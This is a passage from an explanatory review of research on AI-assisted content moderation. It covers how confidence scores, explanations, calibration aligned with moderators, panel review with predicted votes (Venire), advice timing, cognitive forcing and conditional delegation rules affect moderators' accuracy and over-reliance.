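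The results were very different when 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six questions in ten.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
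| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. The paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting errors, which is probably a copying mistake, but the lead of at least 17 points is large.

The quality of the probabilities may explain much of the contrast. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probability over several options when it was unsure. On the logic questions, it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the numbers were a poor guide to its mistakes. Students can also check a written argument about a logic question line by line, but a written account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. Cohen and colleagues caution that they cannot separate these explanations because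 the experiments used different models, materials and tasks.

Moderating a written post is more like the logic questions than the puzzles. But the earlier fact-checking study also used text, and the AI's reasoning led people to accept its errors. A moderator can check a reason such as "this phrase threatens the other user" against the post, but a claim about the poster's intentions is much harder to check.

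### Clues about toxicity

Guo and colleagues tested reasons of this kind on a task close to moderation. They recruited 232 US crowdworkers, who each read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the last reply was toxic. The conversations came from DICES, a dataset in which many annotators labelled each conversation. The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the majority label.

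All participants saw an existing label from one demographic group of annotators, Asian millennial women with a college degree. For a quarter of the conversations they saw nothing else. For the others, they saw one of three kinds of help:

- **A toxicity label.** A trained model gave its own answer without a reason.
- **General patterns.** A second system listed features that tend to predict toxicity, such as explicit insults.
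- **Complementary signals.** A language model pointed out cues that the existing label might have missed, such as "promotes violence", with a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

To find complementary signals, the researchers rewarded the language model during training for naming cues that would improve the best possible decision by someone who had the existing label. The model received no reward for cues that only supported the label.

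Participants were right 60.9% of the time with complementary signals, 49.8% with no extra help, 48.2% with the AI's label and 48.0% with general patterns. Each participant used all four versions, in varying orders, which makes the 11-point advantage of complementary signals over no extra help fairly convincing. That advantage varied considerably between people.

Participants' overall accuracy was surprisingly low, however. On the study's full test set, the existing label matched the majority 84.7% of the time. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, participants could have scored far higher by copying the label shown on their screen. They apparently rejected many correct labels, and the AI's extra label did not change that. Some participants may also have understood the question but disagreed with the majority about what is toxic, which the study counts as an error.

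Participants never saw a confidence score, so the experiment does not show whether one would have helped. The results suggest that a moderator who doubts an AI's verdict may gain more from a specific, checkable clue than from a second verdict.

### Fitting the score to the moderator's own confidence

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still mislead a sensible moderator. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this mathematically in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). Their proof relies on the fact that moderators combine the classifier's score with their own view of the post.

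Suppose a moderator sees 200 posts, and the classifier gives each one either a 0.60 or a 0.80 chance of breaking the rule. The posts at 0.80 contain open insults. If the moderator leans towards keeping one, it is usually because they recognise two friends joking. The posts at 0.60 are vaguer, and leaning towards keeping one may mean only that the moderator missed a veiled insult. The table uses invented numbers to show how many posts break the rule.

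| Moderator's own view | Classifier gives 0.60 | Classifier gives 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards keeping | 28 of 50 (56%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Leans towards removing | 32 of 50 (64%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All posts | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration. The moderator's own view is also informative, since 80% of the posts they lean towards removing break the rule, compared with 51% of the rest. But when they lean towards keeping a post, a higher score means a violation is less likely.

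If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to remove everything except the 20 posts in the top right cell, which gives 144 right decisions. This policy requires the moderator to remove a post at 0.60 and keep one at 0.80 while feeling the same about both, which looks irrational to anyone who sees only the scores. A moderator who always treats a higher score as a stronger reason for removal does best by removing all 200 posts, which gives 140 right decisions.

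The remedy is to make the score fit the moderator's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned if the chance of a violation never falls when the score and the moderator's suspicion both rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. One way to align the score is to calibrate it separately for each level of the moderator's confidence. In the example, the system would show 0.56 or 0.40 when the moderator leans towards keeping the post, and 0.64 or 0.90 when they lean towards removing it. Removing posts that score above 0.50 then gives all 144 right decisions.

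Alignment doesn't have to be perfect. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, their theorem limits the loss of accuracy to 2.5α, where α is roughly the largest remaining reversal in the chance of a violation. A reversal of two percentage points would reduce accuracy by at most five percentage points, and usually by less.

To test the idea, the two researchers reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, predicting incomes and detecting sarcasm in text from Reddit. People had recorded their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. As the theory assumes, they moved further towards "yes" on average as the AI's confidence in "yes" increased, whatever their starting view.

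Seeing the AI's confidence improved people's ability to tell the two possible answers apart on every task. But people with this help did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the AI's confidence scores were almost perfectly aligned with people's own confidence. On the sarcasm task, which is the closest to moderation, the scores were less well aligned and people did not do better than the AI.

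This pattern supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because the four tasks differed in many other ways. The researchers did not test the effect of changing the alignment while keeping the task the same, so they urge caution.

Other evidence confirms that people's own confidence affects how they use advice. In a first experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues looked at puzzles where a student's initial answer differed from the AI's. Students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. This is sensible only if students are more likely to be right when they are more confident.

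This kind of calibration would be difficult for a platform, because it would have to record each moderator's view before showing the score and collect enough checked decisions at each confidence level. A large company might manage this for groups of similar moderators, but a volunteer team with a few hundred decisions a month probably could not.

### From crowdworkers to moderators

Moderators usually know more about the rules and the community than a classifier does, so they should be able to correct more of its errors than the crowdworkers who guessed incomes. But they need time to use this knowledge. The fact-checkers spent about four minutes on each low-confidence sentence, far longer than a busy moderator has for most posts, and all nine kinds of help made them slower.

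Moderators judge hundreds of posts a day, so their experience probably makes them more like the practised fact-checkers than the beginners. This is a reason to expect evidence to help them less and to be wary of showing them everything at once. Professionals may also be harder to mislead, since the Snapchat moderators in the earlier experiment by Calabrese and colleagues were not significantly less accurate when explanations were wrong. But those explanations concerned the rule a post was said to break, and the experiment did not test confidence scores.

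A fact-checker can also look up a definite answer, such as whether strawberries contain vitamin C. A moderator judging whether a bombing survivor's joke mocks other victims has no such answer to look up, though the rest of the thread and past decisions on similar posts might help. Two careful moderators may still disagree after reading that evidence, and an experiment that scores them against a majority label would count one of them as wrong.

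The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to what a moderation team would gain. The risk that people will accept a displayed verdict when it is wrong seems more likely to carry over to moderation, since raters did this even when they had minutes to check and money at stake. A platform can test for this by measuring moderators' accuracy separately on posts where the classifier is right and where it is wrong.

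### The case for showing confidence anyway

Despite these results, hiding confidence has a drawback. Moderators who see only the classifier's label can't tell a label with a 55% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance. In the income experiment, people who saw no confidence figure followed the AI about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. People who saw the figure followed the AI more often when its confidence was high. Seeing it might also have improved their answers if they had known things the AI did not, as moderators often do.

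The experiments also provide little evidence about how people divide their time. A moderator with 400 posts to judge cannot open every thread, and a tested score could help them choose which labels to spend more time checking. Most of these studies measured accuracy on each item, so they would miss this benefit.

The score is most useful in a mixed queue, where it varies widely from post to post, and when the platform has checked that the classifier is wrong more often when the score is low. In a queue of only doubtful posts, the platform could hide the label and score and instead show the thread, the relevant rule and similar past cases. For "Fresh snow, message me", the moderator would see the account's earlier posts about ski lessons before any verdict from the classifier.

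## Sending disputed cases to several moderators

A single moderator can settle "Fresh snow, message me" by checking the account's history. The bombing survivor's bitter joke is harder because informed moderators can disagree about it. If one moderator decides alone, the outcome depends on who happens to open the case first. Some teams have several moderators vote on such cases instead, which is called panel review. A model that predicts moderators' votes can help a team choose which cases deserve the extra work.

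### How often moderators of one community disagree

Two studies asked Reddit moderators to judge past comments from their own forum. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy et al., 2023), four of the debating forum's 19 moderators judged 134 comments, with two moderators judging each one. In the other study, 222 comments from Reddit's science forum each received two judgments. Lucas's 2019 thesis, *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, also covers that forum. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports disagreement rates for both forums.

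| Forum | Between two moderators | Between a moderator and the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView | 13% to 16% | 26% or 28% |
| Science forum | 23% | 26% or 28% |

The papers report these figures inconsistently. The 2023 study gives the first rate as 14% in one place and 16% in another, while *Venire* gives 13%. *Venire* also lists the 28% and 26% in an order that does not match the sample sizes beside them, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which forum.

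Moderators disagreed with the original decisions more often than with each other. The r/ChangeMyView survey showed moderators only the comment, the comment it replied to and the post that started the thread, so whoever made the original decision may have had more context. The disagreement rates also don't represent ordinary traffic, because the r/ChangeMyView researchers deliberately included many reported and removed comments. The sample had only 134 comments, so the disagreement rate between two moderators could be about six percentage points too high or too low by chance.

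Moderation logs show far fewer disagreements. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million actions by moderators and bots in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, up to November 2022. They called a comment disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. For example, a filter for racism caught the word "europoor" in someone's joke about their own body fat, a mistake that one moderator can correct without a panel.

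Only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human decision, or fewer than 1% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs. The survey comments may have been harder to judge than average, but a gap this large suggests that most disagreements go unnoticed because nobody judges the comment a second time.

The paper also reports that one in seven cases was disputed, but that figure is the share of actions that were disputed. Each disputed comment has at least two actions, so fewer than one comment in twelve was disputed. The paper attributes 54% of the disputed actions to cases involving only humans, which would require more than 25 actions per case. The 54% is more likely the share of disputed actions that humans took.

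Human moderators who overruled another human moderator had served 51 days longer, on average, than the person they overruled. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct newer ones. But 51 days is a small difference among people whose start dates span 13 years, and the logs record only who acted last, so they can't establish whose decision was right.

Language models did poorly on comments that human moderators had disputed. Llama 70B, the best of six models overall, had an F1 score of about 0.51 on these comments, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a comment's text may not contain the information needed to settle the dispute. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones, but they tested neither option.

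### Predicting each moderator's vote

Venire is a research system that recommends Reddit comments for panel review. Its main difficulty is that moderation logs usually contain one decision per comment, which leaves few recorded disagreements to learn from. Venire instead learns how each moderator tends to decide.

During training, the system puts a marker identifying the moderator before each comment's text, and the language model BERT learns to predict that moderator's decision. One moderator may remove sarcastic comments that another would keep. The model can learn this difference even if the two never judged the same comment, because each has judged many similar ones.

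For a new comment, Venire inserts each moderator's marker in turn to predict that moderator's vote. It then calculates the share of moderators predicted to remove the comment, as well as a disagreement score, which is the chance that two of them would decide differently.

Koshy and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, neither labelled by moderators. The first was the toxicity dataset used for jury learning, which has five ratings per comment. For the second, 34 crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility. Only one person labelled each of the 3,280 training comments, to imitate a moderation log, while each of the 200 test comments had ten labels.

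| What the model predicted | Toxicity ratings | Rudeness rule |
|---|---|---|
| One person's label | 82% right (AUC 0.88) | 73% right (AUC 0.82) |
| The majority label | 87% right (AUC 0.92) | 77% right (AUC 0.85) |
| Whether people would be divided | 70% right (AUC 0.69) | 62% right (AUC 0.63) |

The results in the last row are weaker than they look. About 30% of the toxicity comments were divided, which the study defined as a three-to-two split, so a system that always predicted agreement would also be right about 70% of the time. On the rudeness rule, such a system would be right 61% of the time, calculated from the paper's figures. The AUCs show that the model can rank comments by likely disagreement, but not very well.

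Predicting agreement was hard for people too. The crowdworkers earned 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether six others would largely agree, and they were right 62% of the time, the same as the model.

### Why the most disputed cases gain least

The researchers then simulated panels using the labels they had already collected. One randomly chosen person made the first decision. If the system sent the comment to a panel, a second person voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers counted the outcome as consistent if it matched the majority vote of everyone who had labelled the comment.

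The most effective method sent panels the comments where the first decision conflicted most with the predicted majority. On the toxicity data, it came close to the consistency of full panel review after sending just over 30% of comments to panels. On the rudeness rule, it had to send about 60%. The rudeness model had much less training data and only one label per comment, among other differences, and the study cannot show which difference mattered most.

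Choosing the comments with the highest disagreement scores did not seem to improve consistency on the toxicity data, although it found more disagreements than random selection did. If a team is split 50/50 over the survivor's joke, a panel of three is as likely to keep it as to remove it, and so is a single moderator. Using panels for 100 such cases would take about 150 extra votes, a second vote on every case and a tie-breaker on half of them, without making the outcomes more predictable.

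Now suppose the team has 100 comments that 90% of its moderators would remove.

| Policy | Outcomes matching the majority | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator decides | 90 | 0 |
| Every comment goes to a panel | 97 | 118 |
| Only first decisions that conflict with the majority go to a panel | 98 | 19 |

If a share p of the team holds the majority view, a panel of three matches it with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.972 when p is 0.9. Under the last policy, only about ten comments go to a panel, all of which the first moderator kept. The next two moderators both vote to remove a comment with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the expected number of decisions that match the majority is 90 + 10 × 0.81 = 98.1. This is slightly better than full panel review, which also reopens decisions that match the majority and occasionally lets two dissenters overturn them.

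The example assumes that the system always predicts the majority correctly, and Venire sometimes does not. But it shows why a high disagreement score is a poor reason to expect a more consistent outcome. If the system ignores the first decision, the gain from a panel is 3p² − 2p³ − p. This gain is greatest when about 79% of the team agree and zero when the team is evenly split.

A panel on an evenly split case can still show the team that moderators read a rule differently, so the team can rewrite it. The disagreement score is useful for that purpose.

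Later research has tried other ways to find disputed cases. Wawer and Chudziak used disagreement among AI agents. Yadav warns that relying on a model's confidence can keep satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language away from human review, and recommends checking any escalation signal against people's actual disagreement. Neither Yadav nor Wawer and Chudziak tested panels of moderators.

### What the moderator sees

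Venire adds its controls to Reddit's review queue. A moderator can decide a case alone or start a panel. A panel case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Any member of the team can take part, but can't see colleagues' votes before casting their own.

Moderators can open a histogram of the model's predicted votes for the whole team. The researchers calibrated these predictions with Platt scaling. If the model predicts that fewer than 70% of moderators would agree, the user sees a recommendation beside the histogram to use a panel.

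A moderator who chooses to decide alone sees an alert if the model predicts that fewer than 70% of moderators would agree on a decision, or that at least 80% would disagree with the decision just entered. If the predictions are right, the survivor's joke triggers the alert whatever the moderator decides, while a comment that 90% of the team would remove triggers it only if the moderator keeps it.

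### What moderators said and did

Before building the system, Koshy and colleagues showed mock-ups to eight moderators from different Reddit communities. All eight had already taken steps to avoid disagreements, and five had asked colleagues for second opinions in other channels, such as Discord. Most thought disagreements were rare. But a moderator of r/ChangeMyView said that when one person decides a case, the rest of the team seldom finds out.

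Six moderators thought the predictions could reveal disagreements that their teams were missing, and four saw the system as a way to train new moderators. Five preferred binding votes, while one preferred that colleagues only suggest an action.

Six moderators, five of them from the first group, later used the working system for about 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. They acted as new r/ChangeMyView moderators and applied the rudeness rule to real comments. The predictions came from a model trained on 3,369 decisions by the forum's actual moderators, which was 75% accurate on the test comments.

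All six participants started panels when they were unsure. One hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, which only some people would take as an insult. Five considered a panel when the predictions contradicted their own decision, but only two did so when the predictions showed a divided team. The participants therefore mostly used the predictions in the way that had worked best in the simulations.

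Four moderators described the predictions as a "gut check" and skipped the panel when the model's prediction matched their own judgment. This saves work, but it can hide a shared mistake. For example, if both the moderator and the model miss an emoji's new drug meaning, the moderator will be less likely to seek a second opinion.

The researchers filled in some panel votes beforehand with crowdworkers' answers, so the participants were not a real team voting together. The study did not measure whether Venire made their decisions more consistent. The evidence that it improves consistency comes from the simulations with annotators and crowdworkers.

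### Extra votes and slower decisions

Five of the eight moderators in the first interviews worried about workload. If a team sends 600 of 1,000 cases to panels, it needs at least 600 extra votes, plus a tie-breaker whenever the first two votes differ. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators and found that most regularly left the review queue to look at the conversation, the user's history or past moderation decisions. Every panel member might also have to repeat that search, although Venire lets moderators leave notes for one another.

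Panels could save some work too. One participant in the think-aloud study said they could vote on difficult cases they would otherwise have left for someone else. But the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey already had trouble coordinating reviews within their teams, and open panels would give them more cases to track.

Three moderators in the first interviews expected panels to delay decisions. One said an answer after three days would hardly matter because the post would be gone by then. Another suggested letting the first decision take effect immediately and using the panel as an appeal. This would work for a possible bomb threat, which should not stay online while colleagues vote.

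Four interviewees thought that moderators might not use panels. Two of them doubted that people would recognise when their own decisions needed a second opinion, and one of these two suggested that the model should require a panel rather than recommend one. Another interviewee questioned whether the effort was worthwhile, saying of a fellow moderator, "I agree enough, and that's enough for me".

Users could supply some of the extra votes. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes Fan and Zhang's proposal for "digital juries", randomly selected users who either discuss a case or vote without seeing each other's answers. But in Koshy et al.'s 2023 study, pairs of users disagreed about 28% of the comments from the moderators' survey, while pairs of moderators disagreed about 14%. Users also wanted to remove comments less often than moderators did, so user juries would probably make enforcement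 more lenient.

### Pressure to agree

A panel can be consistent because its members reached the same judgment separately or because they followed one another. *But Can You Draw It Live?* describes an experiment that brought the same jurors back together to judge similar cases without telling them they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion reinforced what most jurors thought at the start.

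Venire hides colleagues' real votes until a moderator has voted, but it shows predicted votes from the start. A newcomer could easily treat these as the team's answer. Three participants in the think-aloud study said the predictions did not affect whether they kept or removed a comment. But one said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would "probably just go with what the model predicts". Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may also have influenced people without their noticing.

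A panel would lose much of its benefit if its moderators copied the model's prediction. Suppose three moderators each match the team's majority view 80% of the time. If they vote independently, the panel's majority matches it about 90% of the time. If all three copy a prediction that matches it 75% of the time, the panel also matches it only 75% of the time, and every vote is unanimous. Retraining the model on those votes, which Koshy and colleagues suggest as a way to improve it, could make it predict more agreement than exists.

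The alert also puts the most pressure on moderators who disagree with the majority. Suppose one moderator belongs to a small religious group and recognises a coded insult that the rest of the team would miss. If that moderator removes the comment, the alert recommends a panel, and two colleagues may vote to restore it. This would count as an improvement in the simulation because the outcome matches the majority. The moderator could explain the insult in a discussion, and one participant in the think-aloud study asked for a discussion stage after the vote.

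Rewarding agreement could increase the pressure. Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, introduced such a reward in September 2022. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), users' ability to keep rating and writing notes depends on how often they have agreed with the system's consensus. A moderation team that assessed newcomers by how often they matched the panel would give them a similar reason to follow the predicted majority. Venire could reduce the temptation by hiding its predictions until the newcomer has entered a decision, as it already does with colleagues' votes.

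## When the classifier should speak, and rules moderators set in advance

Hiding a prediction until a moderator has decided limits its influence, but advice that comes too late is useless. A platform therefore has to choose when the classifier should act alone, when it should send a post to a moderator and when it should do nothing. Moderators can make some of these choices in advance by writing rules for the kinds of post on which they trust the classifier.

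### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule was to choose the option with the highest expected value given that probability.

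In moderation, p is the probability that a post breaks a rule. The table gives invented losses for each choice. Asking the moderator has a higher loss when the post is a violation, because the post stays online while the moderator decides.

| Choice | Post breaks the rule | Post is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | $0 | $3.50 |
| Ask a moderator | $0.80 | $0.30 |
| Leave it up | $2.00 | $0 |

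If the moderator always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

- remove: 3.5(1 − p)
- ask: 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p
- leave up: 2p

Without the option to ask, removing a post is cheaper than leaving it up only above p = 3.5 / 5.5, or about 0.64, so the system would leave "Fresh snow, message me" online at 0.62. With the option to ask, there are two thresholds. Asking is cheaper than leaving the post up above p = 0.20, where 2p = 0.3 + 0.5p, and removing is cheaper than asking above p = 0.80, where 3.5(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Asking about the snow post has an expected cost of $0.61, compared with $1.24 for leaving it up and $1.33 for removing it.

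The earlier cost rule for review also produces a middle band like this one. Horvitz adds that the band should change with the person's attention. If a moderator is halfway through a long thread and an interruption costs $0.60 more, the system should ask only when the probability is between 0.60 and 0.65, and at $0.70 more it should never ask. With the original costs, the band also narrows to between 0.39 and 0.74 if the moderator is wrong 10% of the time.

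LookOut also waited before offering help. Horvitz measured how long users read a message before opening the calendar themselves, and this time increased with message length, up to a point. A moderation tool could also hold back its advice while a moderator reads a long thread. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of choosing one. A platform could similarly limit the sharing of a doubtful post until someone reviews it.

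The calculation requires a calibrated probability and a number for how harmful each type of mistake is, and few volunteer teams could agree on that number for a wrongful removal. LookOut let users set the two thresholds directly, which would be easier for a volunteer team.

### Four times to give advice

Once a moderator has opened a post, the system can show its advice at four different times.

| When the advice appears | Main risk |
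|---|---|
| At once, beside the post | The moderator accepts it without reading the post properly |
| When the moderator clicks a button | A moderator who is wrong but certain never clicks |
| After the moderator's first decision | Every post takes two steps |
| After the first decision, but only if the classifier disagrees | There is no warning when both make the same mistake |

The last option interrupts least, and Venire's alert works similarly, using predicted votes. But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Suppose a moderator is right on 95% of posts and a classifier on 85%, and their errors are independent. On 2,000 posts they will disagree 370 times. The moderator will be wrong in 85 of these cases and right in 285, so more than three-quarters of the alerts will be false alarms. Both will be wrong on another 15 posts, and no alert will appear. Showing an alert only when the classifier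 is highly confident would remove many of the false alarms, provided its confidence separates right labels from wrong ones.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Psychologists call steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think "cognitive forcing". Examples are a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it with 199 US crowdworkers. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time.

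Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. One version of this display also gave a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The three forcing versions made participants click to see the advice, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| Version | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
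|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Advice at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing versions more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, though people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show which timing is best. Adding the confidence percentage to immediate advice made no significant difference either.

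Forcing did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, people identified the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. That difference could be due to chance, but if both this loss and the gain when the AI is wrong are real, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than about a fifth of cases. A platform whose classifier is right on 95% of posts would then lose accuracy by using forcing on every post. It would do better to use it only on labels that are likely to be wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues also suggest saving it for cases where it should help.

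Time is another reason to do so. A 30-second wait on each of 400 posts would take three hours and 20 minutes of a moderator's day.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing versions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. Across the versions with AI, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A platform that chooses a design by asking moderators which they prefer may therefore pick one that leads to over-reliance.

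Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy such work and from 9% to 26% for the rest, so the evidence for unequal benefits is weak.

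### Does deciding first protect the final decision?

Later experiments give mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw an AI's assessment before making their own judgment, and half saw it afterwards.

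In the one case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answers, only 43.2% were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up with the AI's answer. Another 32 must have chosen "medium", so the wrong assessment more often left people undecided than persuaded them.

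A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, had a similar result. Of those who judged first, 31.3% gave the right final answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

A system should therefore record the first decision and not let a moderator simply overwrite it after seeing the advice. Agudo and colleagues propose that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any conflict. For the bombing survivor's joke, that third party could be another moderator who has seen neither answer.

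Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial release, in which people were most accurate when they made their own prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which used route-finding and proofreading tasks, partial explanations that made people work out the rest reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

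Professional moderators may need fewer compulsory checks against over-reliance than crowdworkers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies in which people did not over-rely on automated advice, and all four tested specialists on tasks from their own work. But those specialists may have had more time than a moderator working to a quota. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a ritual or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. For example, a moderator who must enter a decision before seeing the advice could click "remove" every time to reveal the advice.

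### Feedback that argues back

After a person makes a first decision, a system can respond to their reasons instead of giving its own verdict. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, tested this in an experiment modelled on X's Community Notes. They gave 893 Democrats and Republicans in the US ten minutes each to write a note adding context to a political post. GPT-4 then gave feedback that supported the note, opposed it or neutrally restated it, and the writers had seven minutes to revise. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes for helpfulness.

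The more closely a revised note resembled the feedback, the more likely it was to be rated higher than the original. This relationship was stronger for supportive and opposing feedback than for neutral feedback. Among Republican raters, it was also stronger for opposing than for supportive feedback (3.8 compared with 2.2 in the statistical model). Among Democratic raters, the two were almost equal, at about 3.7 each. Telling writers that the feedback came from a human expert instead of an AI did not significantly change how much of it they used.

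Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that opposing feedback brings the largest gains among people who engage with it, but writers used it less than the other two kinds. The researchers assigned the type of feedback at random, but each writer chose how much to use, and those who took up counterarguments may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers measured use by how similar in meaning the revised note was to the feedback, so a note that discusses a counterargument only to rebut it might still score highly. The ratings also measured how helpful the notes were, not whether they were true.

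The fact-checkers in the earlier study by Jain and colleagues gained nothing from seeing arguments for both sides. They saw those arguments before answering, whereas the note writers had already taken a view. A moderation tool could try the note writers' order and wait until the moderator has decided. When a moderator removes the snow post, the tool could show the strongest fact against that decision, such as "This account has posted about ski lessons for two years". Moderators could not spend seven minutes on each post, so the tool would have to show only one short, checkable fact.

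### Letting moderators decide where the classifier acts alone

All these designs need a person to look at each post. In conditional delegation, moderators instead decide in advance where the classifier is reliable enough to act without them. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) used rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the classifier predicts that it is toxic, report it". A plain AutoModerator rule would report every comment containing the word.

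For example, suppose 1,000 comments in a skiing forum contain "snow" and 60 of them advertise drugs. A plain keyword rule reports all 1,000, so its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 6%. If the classifier predicts that 50 of the comments are violations, and 45 of those advertise drugs, a delegation rule reports only those 50 and has a precision of 90%. However, it misses 15 advertisements that the plain rule would have reported.

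The interface works like a search engine for past comments. A moderator types a word, reads comments that contain it, and sees which ones the classifier predicts are toxic. If the predictions look right, the moderator adds the word as a rule. The screen shows how many comments the rule matches and how many of those the classifier predicts are toxic, but not how many predictions are correct, because a real team would not have that figure for new comments.

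Lai and colleagues recruited 240 US crowdworkers and excluded six who failed a basic check. The classifier had learned from Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants wrote rules for more Wikipedia comments, which were familiar to the classifier, and half for Reddit comments, which were not. The classifier's F1 score was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions:

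- comments only, for writing plain keyword rules
- comments with the classifier's predictions
- predictions with highlights on the words behind each one
- predictions, highlights and a list of the 15 words that the classifier relied on most often.

Participants had to write at least ten rules. They earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones.

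On both sites, delegation rules were significantly more precise than the classifier alone. On Wikipedia, they also beat plain keyword rules. One of the most useful rules there covered comments containing the word "you". A plain keyword rule for "you" would report huge numbers of harmless comments, but the classifier was good at identifying when the word was part of an attack.

On Reddit, delegation rules were no more precise than plain rules on average. Some slurs appeared so often in toxic comments that reporting every comment containing them worked about as well as using the classifier. A community whose language is new to the classifier may therefore do better starting with plain rules that send matching posts to a moderator.

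The explanations made people faster but not more accurate. Participants who saw the word list wrote more rules per minute than those who saw only predictions, largely because they copied words from the list. On Reddit, their full sets of rules were less precise than both plain keyword rules and the rules of people who saw only predictions. The list showed the words that the classifier uses most, not those on which it is most reliable. It included a common swear word, which 59% of this group chose even though Reddit users often swear without attacking anyone.

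Compared with the classifier alone, delegation rules improved only precision. They can act only on comments that the classifier already considers toxic, so they never catch more violations than it would. For some teams, fewer false reports are worth that limit. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their classifier in a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. But the delegation experiment tested crowdworkers rather than moderators, who know their community's language better and would keep revising their rules.

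Language models let moderators write rules that no keyword can express, such as "act alone on threats against members, but not on quotations from the news". Mazzoni and Failla found in tests that written rules and past decisions made Jev's confidence more useful, but they did not ask moderators to choose where the model could act alone. The model may also misinterpret a written rule, whereas a moderator can list exactly which posts a keyword rule covers.

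### Flags and advance rules compared

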